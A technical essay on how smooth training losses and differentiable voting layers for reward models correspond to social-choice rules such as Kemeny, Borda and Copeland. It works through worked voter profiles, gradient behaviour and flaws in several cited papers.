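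Kemeny's rule counts every wrongly ordered pair as 1, however large the error, so a smooth loss that matches it must level off as errors grow. A convex loss that slopes downwards at zero cannot level off, because it rises at least as steeply everywhere to the left of zero, where the errors lie.

Theorems support this intuition. *The asymptotics of ranking algorithms* (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2012) shows that minimising any loss that reliably leads to the ranking with the fewest pairwise errors is computationally intractable in general. It also shows that the usual convex losses for pairwise data can lead to the wrong ranking even when the data contain little noise. *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices* (2014) shows that no convex loss can always recover the best ranking of r alternatives unless the model outputs at least r(r − 1)/2 − 2 numbers. For ten responses, the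 model would have to output at least 43 numbers, but a reward model outputs only ten, one per response.

Computing Kemeny's rule is NP-hard, meaning that no method can solve every large instance in a reasonable time unless P = NP. Researchers had known this since 2001 for four voters, or any larger even number. Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, settled the case of three with a proof that the AI model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (2026) reaches the same result and shows that identifying only the winner is also hard with three voters. Because the smooth loss has Kemeny's minimum count as its lower limit, finding its global minimum must be equally hard.

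The difficulty of computing a Kemeny ranking comes from the number of alternatives. Four responses to a prompt have only 24 possible rankings, and a computer can check them all instantly. For larger sets there are fast approximations, and Phung and Hamel (2026), in *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem*, list several with guarantees. Sorting by Copeland score never produces more than four times the minimum number of disagreements. Sorting by total preference share, which is Borda's rule when every voter ranks everything, never produces more than five times the minimum. Soft Condorcet Optimization has no comparable guarantee under gradient descent, but Phung and Hamel count it among the few approximate methods that respect Condorcet winners.

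In practice, non-convexity causes trouble mainly through poor local minima and plateaus. Poor local minima appear when majorities form a cycle. Suppose 70% of voters prefer A to B, 65% prefer B to C and 55% prefer C to A. Kemeny's rule overrides the narrowest majority and returns the ranking A, B, C. But if training has already placed B well above C and C well above A, small changes to the scores only increase the loss, and the model is stuck with a ranking that overrides the 70% majority.

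A Condorcet winner can't get caught in this way if each alternative has its own score within a fixed range. The loss falls as the winner's score rises, whatever the other scores are, so no local minimum has that score below the upper limit. The score can still stall on a plateau where the gradient is too small to move it noticeably. This presumably happened in some of the PrefLib profiles where the Condorcet winner didn't come first.

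The first section described a plateau with B's score fixed at 0, C's at 1 and A's starting at 2, where the hard count gives no hint that A should come down. The smooth loss does give one, but only at suitable temperatures:

- at τ = 1, gradient descent pushes A up, with a force of 0.33, because the unanimous preference for A over B dominates;
- at τ = 0.25, it pushes A down, with a force of 0.064;
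- at τ = 0.1, it still pushes A down, but the force is only 0.0005.

A natural remedy is to start with a large τ and lower it during training, so that the scores pass through the useful temperatures before reaching the sharp ones. The consistency theorem gives a reason to try this, because it describes the optimum as τ falls. But the theorem assumes an exact minimum at every temperature, and if τ falls too fast, the network could get stuck in an order close to Borda's. Lanctot and colleagues kept τ constant within each run, and An and colleagues compared a grid of fixed values in their synthetic experiments, so neither paper tests a schedule.

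### From Borda to Kemeny by changing one setting

The loss depends only on Δ/τ, so multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing the temperature τ by ten. If nothing limits the scores, the model can undo any choice of τ by rescaling them, so τ does not affect the optimal ranking. The temperature matters only when something constrains the scale of the scores, such as a permitted range, a penalty or a limit on training time.

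Neither paper works out the penalized case for this loss, but the derivation is short. The penalized loss weights each pair of alternatives by its preference shares and adds (λ/2)Δ² per pair, where λ is the strength of the penalty.

If λ is large, all the gaps stay small compared with τ, and the logistic curve is practically a straight line there:

σ(−Δ/τ) ≈ ½ − Δ/(4τ).

The votes on a pair now contribute a constant minus (majority margin) × Δ/(4τ). Setting the derivative to zero, with the scores averaging zero over m alternatives, gives

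r(a) = (sum of a's majority margins) / (4λτm).

Borda's rule ranks alternatives by the sum of their majority margins. A smooth Kemeny loss with a strong penalty therefore produces the same ranking.

If λ is tiny, the model can separate the alternatives' scores by many multiples of τ with almost no penalty, which brings the total loss arbitrarily close to Kemeny's minimum. The loss averages disagreement counts over noisy rankings, so it can be that low only if nearly all of those rankings are Kemeny-optimal. The scores themselves must then be in Kemeny's order.

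For the five voters at τ = 1, solving for the minimum numerically gives the following.

| Penalty λ | Gap between the top two | Gap from A down to B | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A leads C by 0.03 | 0.17 | A, C, B |
| 0.1 | A leads C by 0.14 | 1.17 | A, C, B |
| 0.01 | C leads A by 0.93 | 2.71 | C, A, B |
| 0.001 | C leads A by 2.88 | 4.43 | C, A, B |

The winner changes at λ ≈ 0.043. At other temperatures τ, the result depends only on λτ², so at λ = 0.01, raising τ from 1 to 3 changes the winner from C to A, even though the votes and the loss formula stay the same.

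This does not contradict the theorem on Condorcet winners, which assumes that raising C's score incurs no penalty until it reaches the limit. Here, every increase adds to the penalty. The ranking can therefore depend on how a developer keeps the scores finite. Under a fixed range, C can at worst tie with A at the optimum, whereas a penalty or an early stop can put A ahead. Reward models rarely use exactly this penalty, but weight decay, which penalises large network parameters, and short training runs also hold scores down. A developer who chooses this loss to get Kemeny's rule should check that typical score gaps are several times τ at the end of training.

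The gaps also matter at the policy stage. Here they mostly reflect λ, whereas under the logistic loss they reflect, imperfectly, how divided the voters are. With β = 10, C's lead of 0.93 multiplies its odds against A by roughly ten thousand, although the vote was three to two, and a weaker penalty would make the factor far larger. A value of β chosen for a logistic reward model would therefore need to be retuned.

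### Networks trained with the loss

In Soft Condorcet Optimization each agent's rating is a free parameter, so a new agent has no rating until it has played. But a reward model has to score responses it has never seen. The first network trained with this loss to score unseen items ranked colours. In *Approximating Condorcet Ordering for Vector-valued Mathematical Morphology*, Valle, Velasco-Forero and colleagues (2025) work on image filters that replace each pixel with the largest or smallest value nearby. This is straightforward for grey levels, but colours have three components and no natural order. Their three voters are simple orderings. One compares colours by red, then green, then blue, another starts with green, and the third starts with blue.

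Valle and colleagues trained a network with 64 hidden units to turn a colour's three components into one score. They used the smooth Kemeny loss at τ = 1 on the 102,400 pixels of a hundred small photographs. The loss was about as low on another hundred photographs, so the learned order extends to new colours. Filters based on this order produced more regular images than filters based on Borda's rule or on any of the three original orderings. Regularity is a goal of image processing, but they did not measure how far the learned order was from the exact Kemeny ranking.

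Researchers have also trained language models with this loss, for reasons unrelated to voting. To tolerate wrong labels, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use losses whose values for a label and its opposite sum to a constant, as σ(−z) and σ(z) do. If a fraction ε of the labels is flipped at random, the expected loss becomes (1 − 2ε) times the original plus a constant, so the same parameters minimize it when ε < ½.

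They used the loss in DPO, with the logistic loss as the baseline. They trained Llama-3.2 3B on 20,000 comparisons from each of two public datasets, with up to 40% of the labels flipped. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the model's answers were more helpful than reference answers.

| Dataset and share of flipped labels | Logistic loss (DPO) | Smooth Kemeny loss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH, none | 84.5% | 85.8% |
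| Anthropic HH, 40% | 79.6% | 82.1% |
| UltraFeedback, none | 60.3% | 63.3% |
| UltraFeedback, 40% | 55.5% | 60.7% |

This is evidence that the loss can train a real language model despite being non-convex and giving almost no weight to gross errors. It provides little evidence about Kemeny's rule, because random flips shrink all majority margins by the same factor, which changes neither Kemeny's ranking nor Borda's. With unlimited data and unconstrained scores, the logistic loss would therefore keep its ranking too. The advantage must come from finite data or from how the network learns.

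Nishimori and colleagues also state a theorem that a broad class of losses, including both of these, recovers the true order whenever majority preferences agree with it. The five voters are a counterexample for the logistic loss. The proof fails because it uses the best score gap for each pair separately, even though the pairs share scores. For the smooth Kemeny loss, the conclusion holds in the limit of unbounded scores, because every pair's best gap is infinite and spreading the alternatives out in majority order brings all the gaps towards their best values at once.

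## Copeland's rule as a loss and as a change of labels

Copeland's rule ranks alternatives by how many majority contests they win, so a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous one. Unlike Kemeny's rule, it needs no search over rankings. An and colleagues propose a smooth loss for it. For a recorded comparison with label y and score gap Δ, the loss is

−y · tanh[β(σ(Δ/τ) − ½)] + (λ/2)Δ².

σ(Δ/τ) is the model's predicted win rate for a, so σ(Δ/τ) − ½ is positive when the model puts a ahead. The tanh function squashes this difference, and β (unrelated to the β of the policy stage) sets how quickly it levels off. With τ = 1 and β = 4, the tanh term is 0.45 at a gap of 0.5, 0.73 at a gap of 1 and 0.95 at a gap of 3, and never exceeds 0.97. The factor −y makes this term lower the loss when the model agrees with the voter and raise it when they disagree. The last term keeps gaps finite by penalising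 large ones.

### What happens on a single pair

On one isolated pair, the smooth Copeland loss comes much closer than the logistic loss to treating all majorities alike, as its designers intended. With τ = 1, β = 4 and λ = 0.01, the best score gap is about 1.85 when 60% of voters prefer a to b and about 2.57 when 90% do. Under the logistic loss, the corresponding gaps are 0.41 and 2.20.

An and colleagues prove that the best gap for a single pair is finite and has the sign of the majority margin. As λ goes to zero, the gap grows without limit unless the pair is tied. But the logistic loss, which implements Borda's rule, also gives the correct sign for a single pair.

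The paper also includes a false proposition that, if the voter prefers a, gradient descent widens the gap whenever |Δ| is below β/(4τλ), which is 100 at the settings above. At Δ = 10, the tanh term pushes the gap up with a force of about 0.00001, while the penalty pulls it down with a force of 0.1. The proof treats the tanh term's maximum force, which occurs at Δ = 0, as if it applied everywhere. In fact, gradient descent widens the gap only up to about 2.7 and narrows it beyond that. Without such a reversal, a unanimous pair would have no finite best gap. The mistake does little practical harm, but anyone relying on the bound would expect far larger gaps than the loss can produce.

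### Counting the model's wins instead of the voters'

An and colleagues connect the loss with Copeland's rule for several alternatives by defining a soft Copeland score, which is the average of the tanh term over an alternative's opponents. They prove that as the function sharpens, this score approaches the alternative's wins minus its losses, after normalisation.

In this theorem, one alternative "beats" another if the model scores it higher, whatever the voters prefer. If a model ranks five alternatives E, A, B, C, D, their wins minus losses are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and sorting by these numbers returns the model's original ranking. The theorem holds for any fixed set of scores, including random ones and ones fitted with the logistic loss, so it cannot be used to predict which ranking training will produce.

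### The total loss is Kemeny's

An and colleagues say that a loss corresponds to a voting rule if its population objective matches the rule's objective on the rankings the model can produce. By that definition, the smooth Copeland loss corresponds to Kemeny's rule. They do not draw this conclusion, and the derivation below is not from their paper.

When β is small, tanh(x) is close to x, so the loss without its penalty is approximately

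−yβ[σ(Δ/τ) − ½] = β · σ(−yΔ/τ) − β/2.

This is the smooth Kemeny loss from the previous section, multiplied by β and shifted by a constant. The approximation is already good at β = 1, where tanh is at most 8% below its argument. Dividing through by β gives an effective penalty of λ/β. So for the five voters in the running example at τ = 1, the winner changes from C to Borda's winner, A, once λ exceeds roughly 0.043β.

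A large β doesn't help. The tanh term depends on the model's score gap, which is the same for every voter, and only the label y differs between voters. Averaged over all voters, a pair therefore contributes

−(majority margin) × tanh[β(σ(Δ/τ) − ½)],

plus the penalty. In the sharp limit, the tanh term is +1 or −1 depending on which alternative the model ranks higher. The loss then rewards the model for following each majority and charges it for overruling one, in proportion to the size of the margin. This is Kemeny's objective, because overruling a majority adds disagreements equal to its margin in votes. Copeland's rule would have to give every majority the same weight.

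### Twenty voters who separate the rules

Copeland's and Kemeny's rules often agree, and both elect the Condorcet winner if there is one. Telling them apart requires a majority cycle. The following profile of twenty voters is not from the literature either, but was built to make the two rules disagree:

- seven voters rank E, A, B, C, D;
- six rank D, C, B, E, A;
- three rank A, B, C, D, E;
- two rank D, C, E, B, A;
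- one ranks E, B, C, D, A;
- one ranks E, A, D, C, B.

Nine of the ten pairwise contests have a majority of 11 votes to 9, the narrowest possible. In these, A beats B, C and D; B beats C and D; C beats D; E beats B; and C and D beat E. In the tenth, E beats A by 17 votes to 3.

Copeland's rule elects A, which wins three contests. B, C and E win two each and D wins one. Kemeny's ranking is E, A, B, C, D. It contradicts only the narrow majorities for C over E and for D over E, and has 88 disagreements with the voters. The best ranking with A first has 100, mainly because 17 voters prefer E to A. Borda also elects E, with 46 points, and puts A last with 36.

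The smooth Copeland loss never elects A here, for any positive values of β, τ and λ. If A's score is above E's by a gap d, exchanging the two scores leaves the penalty unchanged, and the changes in the comparisons with B cancel. Per voter, the exchange lowers the loss on the pair A and E by 1.4 times the tanh term at d. The comparisons with C and D can raise the loss by at most 0.8 times the same amount, because those majorities are narrow. The exchange therefore lowers the total, so A can't be above E at the optimum.

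Copeland's rule elects A by overriding 17 of the 20 voters, based on three majorities that would each disappear if a single voter switched sides. Many people would prefer E as the winner. But a developer who has chosen Copeland's rule should know that this loss won't implement that rule.

### Why adding up votes leads to Kemeny

A different squashing function would not solve the problem. In the sharp limit, the loss depends only on the ranking and is a sum over votes, so a ranking that has the lowest total for each of two groups of voters also has the lowest total for both groups together. Social choice theorists call this property *consistency*, or separability. Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, show that Kemeny's rule is the only one that satisfies consistency, Condorcet's majority principle (both suitably defined for rules that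 return rankings), the Pareto property and *neutrality* (treating all alternatives alike). So if the limit of a summed loss satisfies the other three conditions, it must be Kemeny's rule.

Copeland's rule violates consistency. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* gives an example with seven alternatives, in which the rule produces the ranking a, b, c, d, e, f, g for a group of five voters and for a group of three, but puts b first for all eight together. In the group of five, b beats a by four votes to one but narrowly loses to f and g, so a has more wins. Adding the other three voters reverses those two defeats, and b still beats a.

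### Taking the majority before fitting

Copeland's rule requires the developer to add up the votes on each pair before turning the total into a win or a loss. The smooth Copeland loss does not implement this rule because it sharpens the model's score gap instead of the vote total.

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) fit the logistic loss to majority labels, with one label per pair. They call the method Copeland RLHF, where RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

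The proof applies the Borda theorem, which says that the fitted scores rank alternatives by the sum of their preference shares, wherever those shares come from. After relabelling, every share is 1 or 0, so an alternative's sum is the number of majority contests it wins. The fitted scores therefore follow Copeland's ranking. For the twenty voters, the logistic loss gives the following scores, shifted to average zero.

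| Alternative | Borda points | Majority wins | Score from the original labels | Score from majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 3 | −0.16 | 0.91 |
| B | 40 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| C | 40 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| D | 38 | 1 | −0.08 | −0.91 |
| E | 46 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.00 |

A moves from last place to first without any change to the loss or the voters.

Xiao and colleagues prove a more general lemma that also covers rules between Borda's and Copeland's. The two directions of a comparison can have any weights that add up to the same constant for every pair. A developer could therefore use soft labels that exaggerate the majority without rounding it to 1. In the twenty voters' original shares, the 85% majority is seven times as far from ½ as a 55% majority. A overtakes E once the soft labels bring that ratio below two.

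Majority labels alone don't determine the voting rule, because the choice of loss still matters when majorities form a cycle. In the sharp limit, fitting the smooth Kemeny loss to these labels would give Slater's rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest majorities, regardless of their size. For the twenty voters, E, A, B, C, D and A, B, C, D, E tie, with each contradicting two majorities. Without a cycle, the choice of loss hardly matters. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* shows that with majority labels, practically any non-decreasing loss returns the majority ranking if the model can produce it. Spreading the scores out in that order brings the loss down to its lower limit, whereas any other order ranks at least one pair against its majority.

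### What majority labels require

Xiao and colleagues' proof assumes that the loss has a minimum at finite scores. With majority labels, no such minimum exists when there is a Condorcet winner, so the proof doesn't cover the profiles to which Condorcet consistency applies. The conclusion still holds if the developer adds a small penalty on squared scores, as with the original labels.

The penalty does affect the size of the gaps between scores. For the five voters of the running example, the majority labels rank C first, A second and B third. If the penalty is 0.005 times each squared score, C leads A by about 3.4, and the model predicts that 97% of voters prefer C to A, although the true share is 60%. A policy trained on these scores will therefore be as confident about a three-to-two majority as about a unanimous one.

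The formula in the paper gives a label only to an alternative with more than half the votes, so an exactly tied pair drops out of the data. The alternatives then no longer all have the same number of comparisons, and the theorem doesn't apply. Recording a tied pair as a soft label of ½ avoids this, since it gives each alternative half a win.

The harder requirement is knowing what the majority prefers. If 55% of voters prefer one response in a pair, a majority of five randomly chosen voters will prefer it only 59% of the time. To be right 95% of the time, a developer would need around 270 voters for that pair. The three to five annotators per pair in HelpSteer2 are enough to identify large majorities but not narrow ones, and Copeland's rule gives both the same weight.

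A developer with too few labels per pair could train a separate model to predict the preference share for any two responses and take the majority from its predictions. That model must be able to predict cycles, which an ordinary reward model cannot do.

With only one label per pair, standard training coincides with Copeland RLHF because there are no labels to pool. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why standard training works well in practice. But the winner among the labels can easily differ from the population's. Suppose a different voter, drawn at random from the group of twenty, labels each pair. E then has a 9.5% chance of winning all four of its contests, and A has only a 2.5% chance. On average E wins 2.3 contests and A wins 1.8, which are their Borda points divided by twenty. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majority rule "largely incidental" and attribute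 it to the cost of collecting more labels.

Even with perfect information, Copeland's rule can produce tied scores. When no pairwise vote is tied, the alternatives all have different numbers of wins only if the majorities form a ranking, so every majority cycle leaves at least two alternatives with equal scores, as with B, C and E. Either the developer or, more likely, the starting model's own probabilities will then break the tie.

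### Checking the axioms

Xiao and colleagues show that their method satisfies pairwise majority consistency and Pareto optimality, and that it elects the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. Pareto optimality holds because if every voter prefers a to b, then a beats b and everything that b beats, so a has at least one more win than b.

An and colleagues' table of which losses satisfy which conditions mixes results from two settings. In the first, the model can give each alternative any score. In the second, the score must be a weighted sum of fixed features, which makes many rankings impossible. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* studies the second setting, and several of its results contradict the table or apply only to that setting.

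| Objective and condition | An and colleagues' table | Any scores allowed | Weighted sums of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss, Pareto optimality | satisfied | satisfied | violated |
| Copeland or another majority-based rule, Pareto optimality | satisfied | satisfied by Copeland | violated |
| Kemeny, Pareto optimality | satisfied | satisfied | violated |
| Kemeny, electing the first choice of more than half the voters | violated | satisfied | violated |

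The last row can't be right if any scores are allowed. An alternative that more than half the voters rank first is a Condorcet winner, and according to the same table, Kemeny's rule elects Condorcet winners. Lanctot and colleagues also list this majority criterion among the properties of Kemeny's rule. The smooth Copeland and smooth Kemeny losses should therefore have identical rows in the sharp limit.

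Part of the confusion arises because the table treats pairwise majority consistency and the Condorcet winner criterion as the same condition. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) distinguish them in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*. One of their methods enforces all majority preferences if there is no cycle, but only the unanimous ones if there is a cycle anywhere. It satisfies pairwise majority consistency, but a cycle among minor alternatives can prevent the Condorcet winner from ranking first.

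The table also marks both Copeland's and Kemeny's rules as violating *local independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which says that removing the top or bottom alternative should not change the order of the rest. Kemeny's rule satisfies this condition, at least when there are no ties, because any better order of the remaining alternatives would also improve the full ranking once the removed one was put back at the top or bottom. Copeland's rule does violate it. In the example with twenty voters, removing D, which came last, leaves A and E tied for first with two wins each.

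## A voting layer in the forward pass

A voting layer in the forward pass counts the votes inside the network, so it has the pairwise totals that Copeland's rule requires. A loss computed separately on each comparison doesn't have these totals. Every step in the layer is smooth, so gradients can flow back through the count to the models that produced the voters' scores.

### From individual scores to a collective choice

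Let s_v(a) be voter v's score for alternative a. On each pair a, b, voter v casts

σ((s_v(a) − s_v(b))/τ)

of a vote for a and the remainder for b. At a small temperature τ this is almost a whole vote for whichever alternative has the higher score.

The layer then pools these votes into a matrix of preference shares,

η(a,b) = Σ_v w_v · σ((s_v(a) − s_v(b))/τ),

where the voter weights w_v are non-negative and add up to 1. Unlike a reward model with one score per response, this matrix can represent a majority cycle.

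The choice of voting rule comes in only now, as a formula for the collective score S(a). Sums over b run over a's opponents.

| Rule | Collective score S(a) |
|---|---|
| Borda | Σ_b η(a,b) |
| Copeland | Σ_b tanh[κ(η(a,b) − ½)] |
| Maximin | −μ · log Σ_b e^(−η(a,b)/μ) |
| Plurality | Σ_v w_v · e^(s_v(a)/τ) / Σ_c e^(s_v(c)/τ) |
| Positional scoring | Σ_v w_v · Σ_i p_i · P_v(i,a) |

In the Copeland formula, the sharpness κ sets how steeply a preference share turns into a win or a loss. The maximin formula is a soft minimum of width μ, which approaches alternative a's worst result as μ shrinks. Plurality uses a softmax to divide each voter's single vote among the alternatives, so a clear favourite gets nearly all of it. Positional scoring awards p_i points for position i, and P_v(i,a) is the extent to which voter v puts a in that position. Plurality and positional scoring use the voters' scores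 directly because the matrix of shares does not record who ranked what first.

If the network must output a winner rather than scores, a final softmax gives each alternative a winning probability proportional to e^(S(a)/T), where S(a) is the alternative's score and T is an output temperature.

An and colleagues use the same tanh in their soft Copeland loss, but here it acts on the pooled share instead of the model's score gap.

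### One setting between Borda and Copeland

With hard comparisons and equal weights, the five voters of the running example give the following scores.

| Layer | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 1.40 | 0.40 | 1.20 | A |
| Copeland, κ = 1 | 0.36 | −0.56 | 0.20 | A |
| Copeland, κ = 10 | 0.24 | −1.76 | 1.52 | C |
| Maximin, μ = 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.53 | C |
| Plurality | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.60 | C |

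The two Copeland rows use the same votes and formula. When κ is small, tanh(x) is close to x, so the score is approximately κ times the Borda score minus a constant, the same for every alternative. A's unanimous win over B then counts five times as much as C's three-to-two win over A. At κ = 10, the unanimous win counts as 1.00 and the narrow one as 0.76, so C's two narrow wins are enough for it to win. The winner changes from A to C at κ ≈ 3.2.

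The maximin layer behaves similarly. A very wide soft minimum is an average over opponents, apart from a constant, so the layer elects the Borda winner whenever μ is above about 0.42.

For the twenty voters in the previous section, the Copeland layer elects A once κ exceeds about 11, whereas the soft Copeland loss never elects A.

How sharp is sharp enough depends on the number of voters. With hard comparisons, an odd number n of equally weighted voters and m alternatives, a Condorcet winner is sure to come first if

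tanh(κ/2n) ≥ (m − 2)/m.

This follows from the worst case, in which the Condorcet winner wins every contest by one vote and a rival wins all its other contests unanimously. For three alternatives and five voters, the condition gives κ ≥ 3.5, slightly more than this profile needs. For four alternatives and 1,001 voters, it gives κ of about 1,100. Few real profiles are that close, but a κ chosen by experimenting on a small panel may not behave the same way on a large one.

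κ can be understood more intuitively as the size of a jury of randomly drawn voters. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) fine-tunes a language model that will answer a question N times and return its most common answer. To make this trainable, it approximates success by the binomial probability that at least k of the N answers are right. The same formula gives the probability that most of N randomly drawn voters prefer a to b, which a developer could use instead of tanh. With N = 1, this probability is the share of voters who prefer a to b, which gives Borda's rule. As N grows, the result approaches Copeland's rule. For the five voters, juries of three drawn with replacement still favour A, by 0.70 to 0.59 in average wins minus losses, while juries of five favour C, by 0.73 to 0.63. A jury of about 39 has the same slope at an even split as κ = 10.

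### Hesitant voters cast less than a whole vote

The table above used hard comparisons. With soft comparisons, the size of each voter's score gaps matters, and this can change the result before κ has any effect.

Suppose the three C-voters each score C at 0.90, A at 0.80 and B at 0.20, and the two A-voters each score A at 0.90, B at 0.50 and C at 0.10. At τ = 0.1, a C-voter's 0.10 lead for C over A counts as only 0.73 of a vote. The three C-voters together supply 2.19 votes for C and the A-voters supply almost none, so the layer gives C a 44% share even though three of the five voters prefer it. Increasing κ makes this worse because it sharpens the reversed majority. C regains its majority only when τ falls below about 0.06.

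*Structural Incompatibility of Differentiable Sorting and Within-Vector Rank Normalization* (2025) shows that a common class of differentiable sorting methods has the same dependence on gaps. Their soft ranks change when the scores change, even if their order stays the same.

This is not necessarily a defect. If each voter's model was fitted to that person's choices with the Bradley–Terry model and τ = 1, a soft vote is the predicted probability that the person would pick a over b. The pooled share is then the predicted share of individual judgments that favor a, with a hesitant voter counting partly toward each option. Some developers may want weak preferences to count for less, but soft votes also let the scale of a model's scores determine its voting power. A weaker penalty or a longer training run can widen one voter's score gaps, which gives that voter more influence even if they care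 no more about the outcome.

Standardising each voter's scores over the alternatives on the ballot would remedy this, but it would make the contest between A and C depend on B again. In standardised units, a C-voter's gap between C and A is 0.32 with B on the ballot and 2 without it. Measuring each voter's spread on a fixed set of reference responses avoids this dependence.

A voting layer can also pool the votes by their median instead of their mean. Of the five soft votes for C over A, three are 0.73 and two are close to zero, so the median is 0.73, which correctly indicates a majority for C. With an odd number of equally weighted voters, the median is above ½ exactly when most voters prefer a, whatever the temperature. *∂𝔹 nets* (2023) builds differentiable majority and counting functions that agree exactly with their discrete versions in this way. For inputs of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, its counting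 function returns its largest value for "two low", which is the correct count when the inputs are rounded. The drawback of a median is that only the middle voter receives any gradient.

### Soft ranks for other positional rules

Borda's rule needs no sorting, because summing a voter's soft votes for a over each opponent gives a soft count of the alternatives ranked below a. Sorting is necessary when the points do not fall evenly from one position to the next. For example, if a rule gives three points for first place, one for second and none for third, a's score depends on the degree to which each voter puts a in each place.

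NeuralSort, a method from Grover, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Stochastic Optimization of Sorting Networks via Continuous Relaxations*, supplies this. For one voter's scores s(a) over m alternatives, let D(a) be the sum of the absolute differences between s(a) and all the other scores. The entries for position i are

P(i, ·) = softmax over a of [(m + 1 − 2i) · s(a) − D(a)] / τ.

The coefficient of s(a) is large and positive for first place, which favors the highest score, and large and negative for last place, which favors the lowest. When the number of alternatives is odd, the coefficient for the middle place is zero. That leaves only −D(a), which favors the alternative with the smallest total distance to the others, the median. Here is the result for one of the C-voters at τ = 0.1.

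| Position | C (0.90) | A (0.80) | B (0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.000 |
| Second | 0.268 | 0.730 | 0.002 |
| Third | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.997 |

With three points for first place and one for second, this voter gives C 2.46 points, A 1.54 and B almost none, instead of 3, 1 and 0. Each row adds up to 1, so every voter still gives out four points in total, as it should. The columns need not add up to 1, so an alternative may occupy slightly more or less than one place. Grover and colleagues prove that if there are no ties, the largest entries of the rows fall in different columns and give the correct hard ranking at any positive temperature.

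Sorting methods differ mainly in speed and in where they provide a gradient. *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2026) collects many of them in two software libraries. One of them, FastSoftSort (2020), computes soft ranks without comparing every pair. It negates the scores, divides them by τ, and finds the nearest point in the permutahedron, the set of all averages of possible rankings. At τ = 0.2, the C-voter's soft ranks are 1.25 for C, 1.75 for A and 3 for B. At τ = 0.1, they are exactly 1, 2 and 3. In the version that uses Euclidean distance, the ranks are exact and the gradient is zero once neighbouring scores are at least τ apart. FastSoftSort returns ranks but not the position table, so a developer would have to interpolate the points between ranks.

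*LapSum* (2025) is closer to the soft votes above. Like the Borda layer, it computes a soft rank by adding up one smooth curve per pair, but it uses the Laplace distribution's curve instead of the logistic one.

### The backward pass

During training, a loss L at the end of the network depends on the collective scores. G(a) denotes the derivative of L with respect to S(a), and d is voter v's score gap between a and b. We still need to find how L changes with d.

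Widening d moves part of voter v's vote from b to a, at the rate w_v · σ(d/τ) · σ(−d/τ)/τ. This raises η(a,b) and lowers η(b,a) by the same amount. In the Copeland layer, S(a) then rises by κ · sech²[κ(η(a,b) − ½)] per unit of preference share, where sech²(x) = 1 − tanh²(x), and S(b) falls equally. Multiplying these together gives the contribution of the pair:

∂L/∂d = [G(a) − G(b)] · κ sech²[κ(η(a,b) − ½)] · w_v · σ(d/τ) σ(−d/τ)/τ.

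The gradient for a single score s_v(a) is the sum of this expression over a's opponents. Each factor can shut off the gradient. The difference G(a) − G(b) is zero if the loss would not change when a gained what b lost. The sech² factor depends on how close the vote is:

| Share preferring a to b | κ = 1 | κ = 3 | κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.99 | 2.75 | 4.20 |
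| 0.8 | 0.92 | 1.46 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.002 |

At κ = 10, a pair that splits three to two receives over 2,000 times as much gradient as a unanimous one. The tanh is flat far from zero, so changing a few votes in a one-sided contest barely changes the scores, and the gradient is close to zero. The gradient derived in *Compute Aligned Training* behaves similarly because it is scaled by the probability that the vote falls exactly on the threshold.

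The last factor does the same for individual voters. At τ = 0.05, σ(d/τ)σ(−d/τ)/τ is about 2.1 for a C-voter, whose scores for C and A differ by 0.10, and about 0.000002 for an A-voter, whose scores differ by 0.80. Almost all the gradient therefore goes to voters who score two alternatives nearly equally, on pairs where the electorate is also nearly evenly split.

The Borda layer replaces the sech² factor and its κ with 1, so one-sided contests still contribute to the gradient. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) derives the corresponding derivatives for a Borda score computed from predicted comparisons. Changing the prediction for one pair changes only the scores of that pair's two alternatives, at a constant rate.

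Under maximin, each alternative's gradient goes mostly to its worst contest, however lopsided that contest is. With μ = 0.1, over 99% of A's gradient goes to its contest with C, and 98% of B's goes to its unanimous defeat by A. In the plurality layer, a voter contributes to the gradient only if the softmax divides that voter's first choice between alternatives.

If all the voters' models give nearly equal scores at the start of training, every share is close to ½ and every pair has the same sech² factor. The Copeland layer then has the same derivatives as the Borda layer, multiplied by κ. It behaves differently only once some majorities are clear. If the models get one of those majorities wrong, the Copeland layer will do little to correct it, so the voters' models need a separate source of training or a lower κ early on.

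### Voter weights

Equal weights are the natural default when the voters are people. A developer might instead weight groups by their share of the population to correct for a panel that over-represents some groups.

The weights can also be learned. Zantedeschi, Viallard and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Stochastic Majority Votes by Minimizing a PAC-Bayes Generalization Bound*, do this for classifiers that vote on the correct label. They draw the weights at random from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over weights that add up to 1, and take a hard vote instead of a smoothed one. The expected error has a closed form that is smooth in the distribution's parameters, so gradient descent can minimise a bound on it. That bound covers the average error over random weights. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) extends the approach to a guarantee for a single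 fixed set of weights.

Learning weights by accuracy makes sense if there is a correct label. When preferences conflict, a voter who often disagrees with the training target may simply want something else, and gradient descent would push that voter's weight toward zero. In the extreme case, one voter gets all the weight, and the layer implements a dictatorship.

### Ties and hard winners

Smooth layers handle ties well. An indifferent voter casts half a vote each way, an evenly split pair adds zero to both Copeland scores, and a softmax gives tied alternatives equal probabilities. Hard sorting usually breaks ties by the order in which the alternatives are listed, which introduces a small bias.

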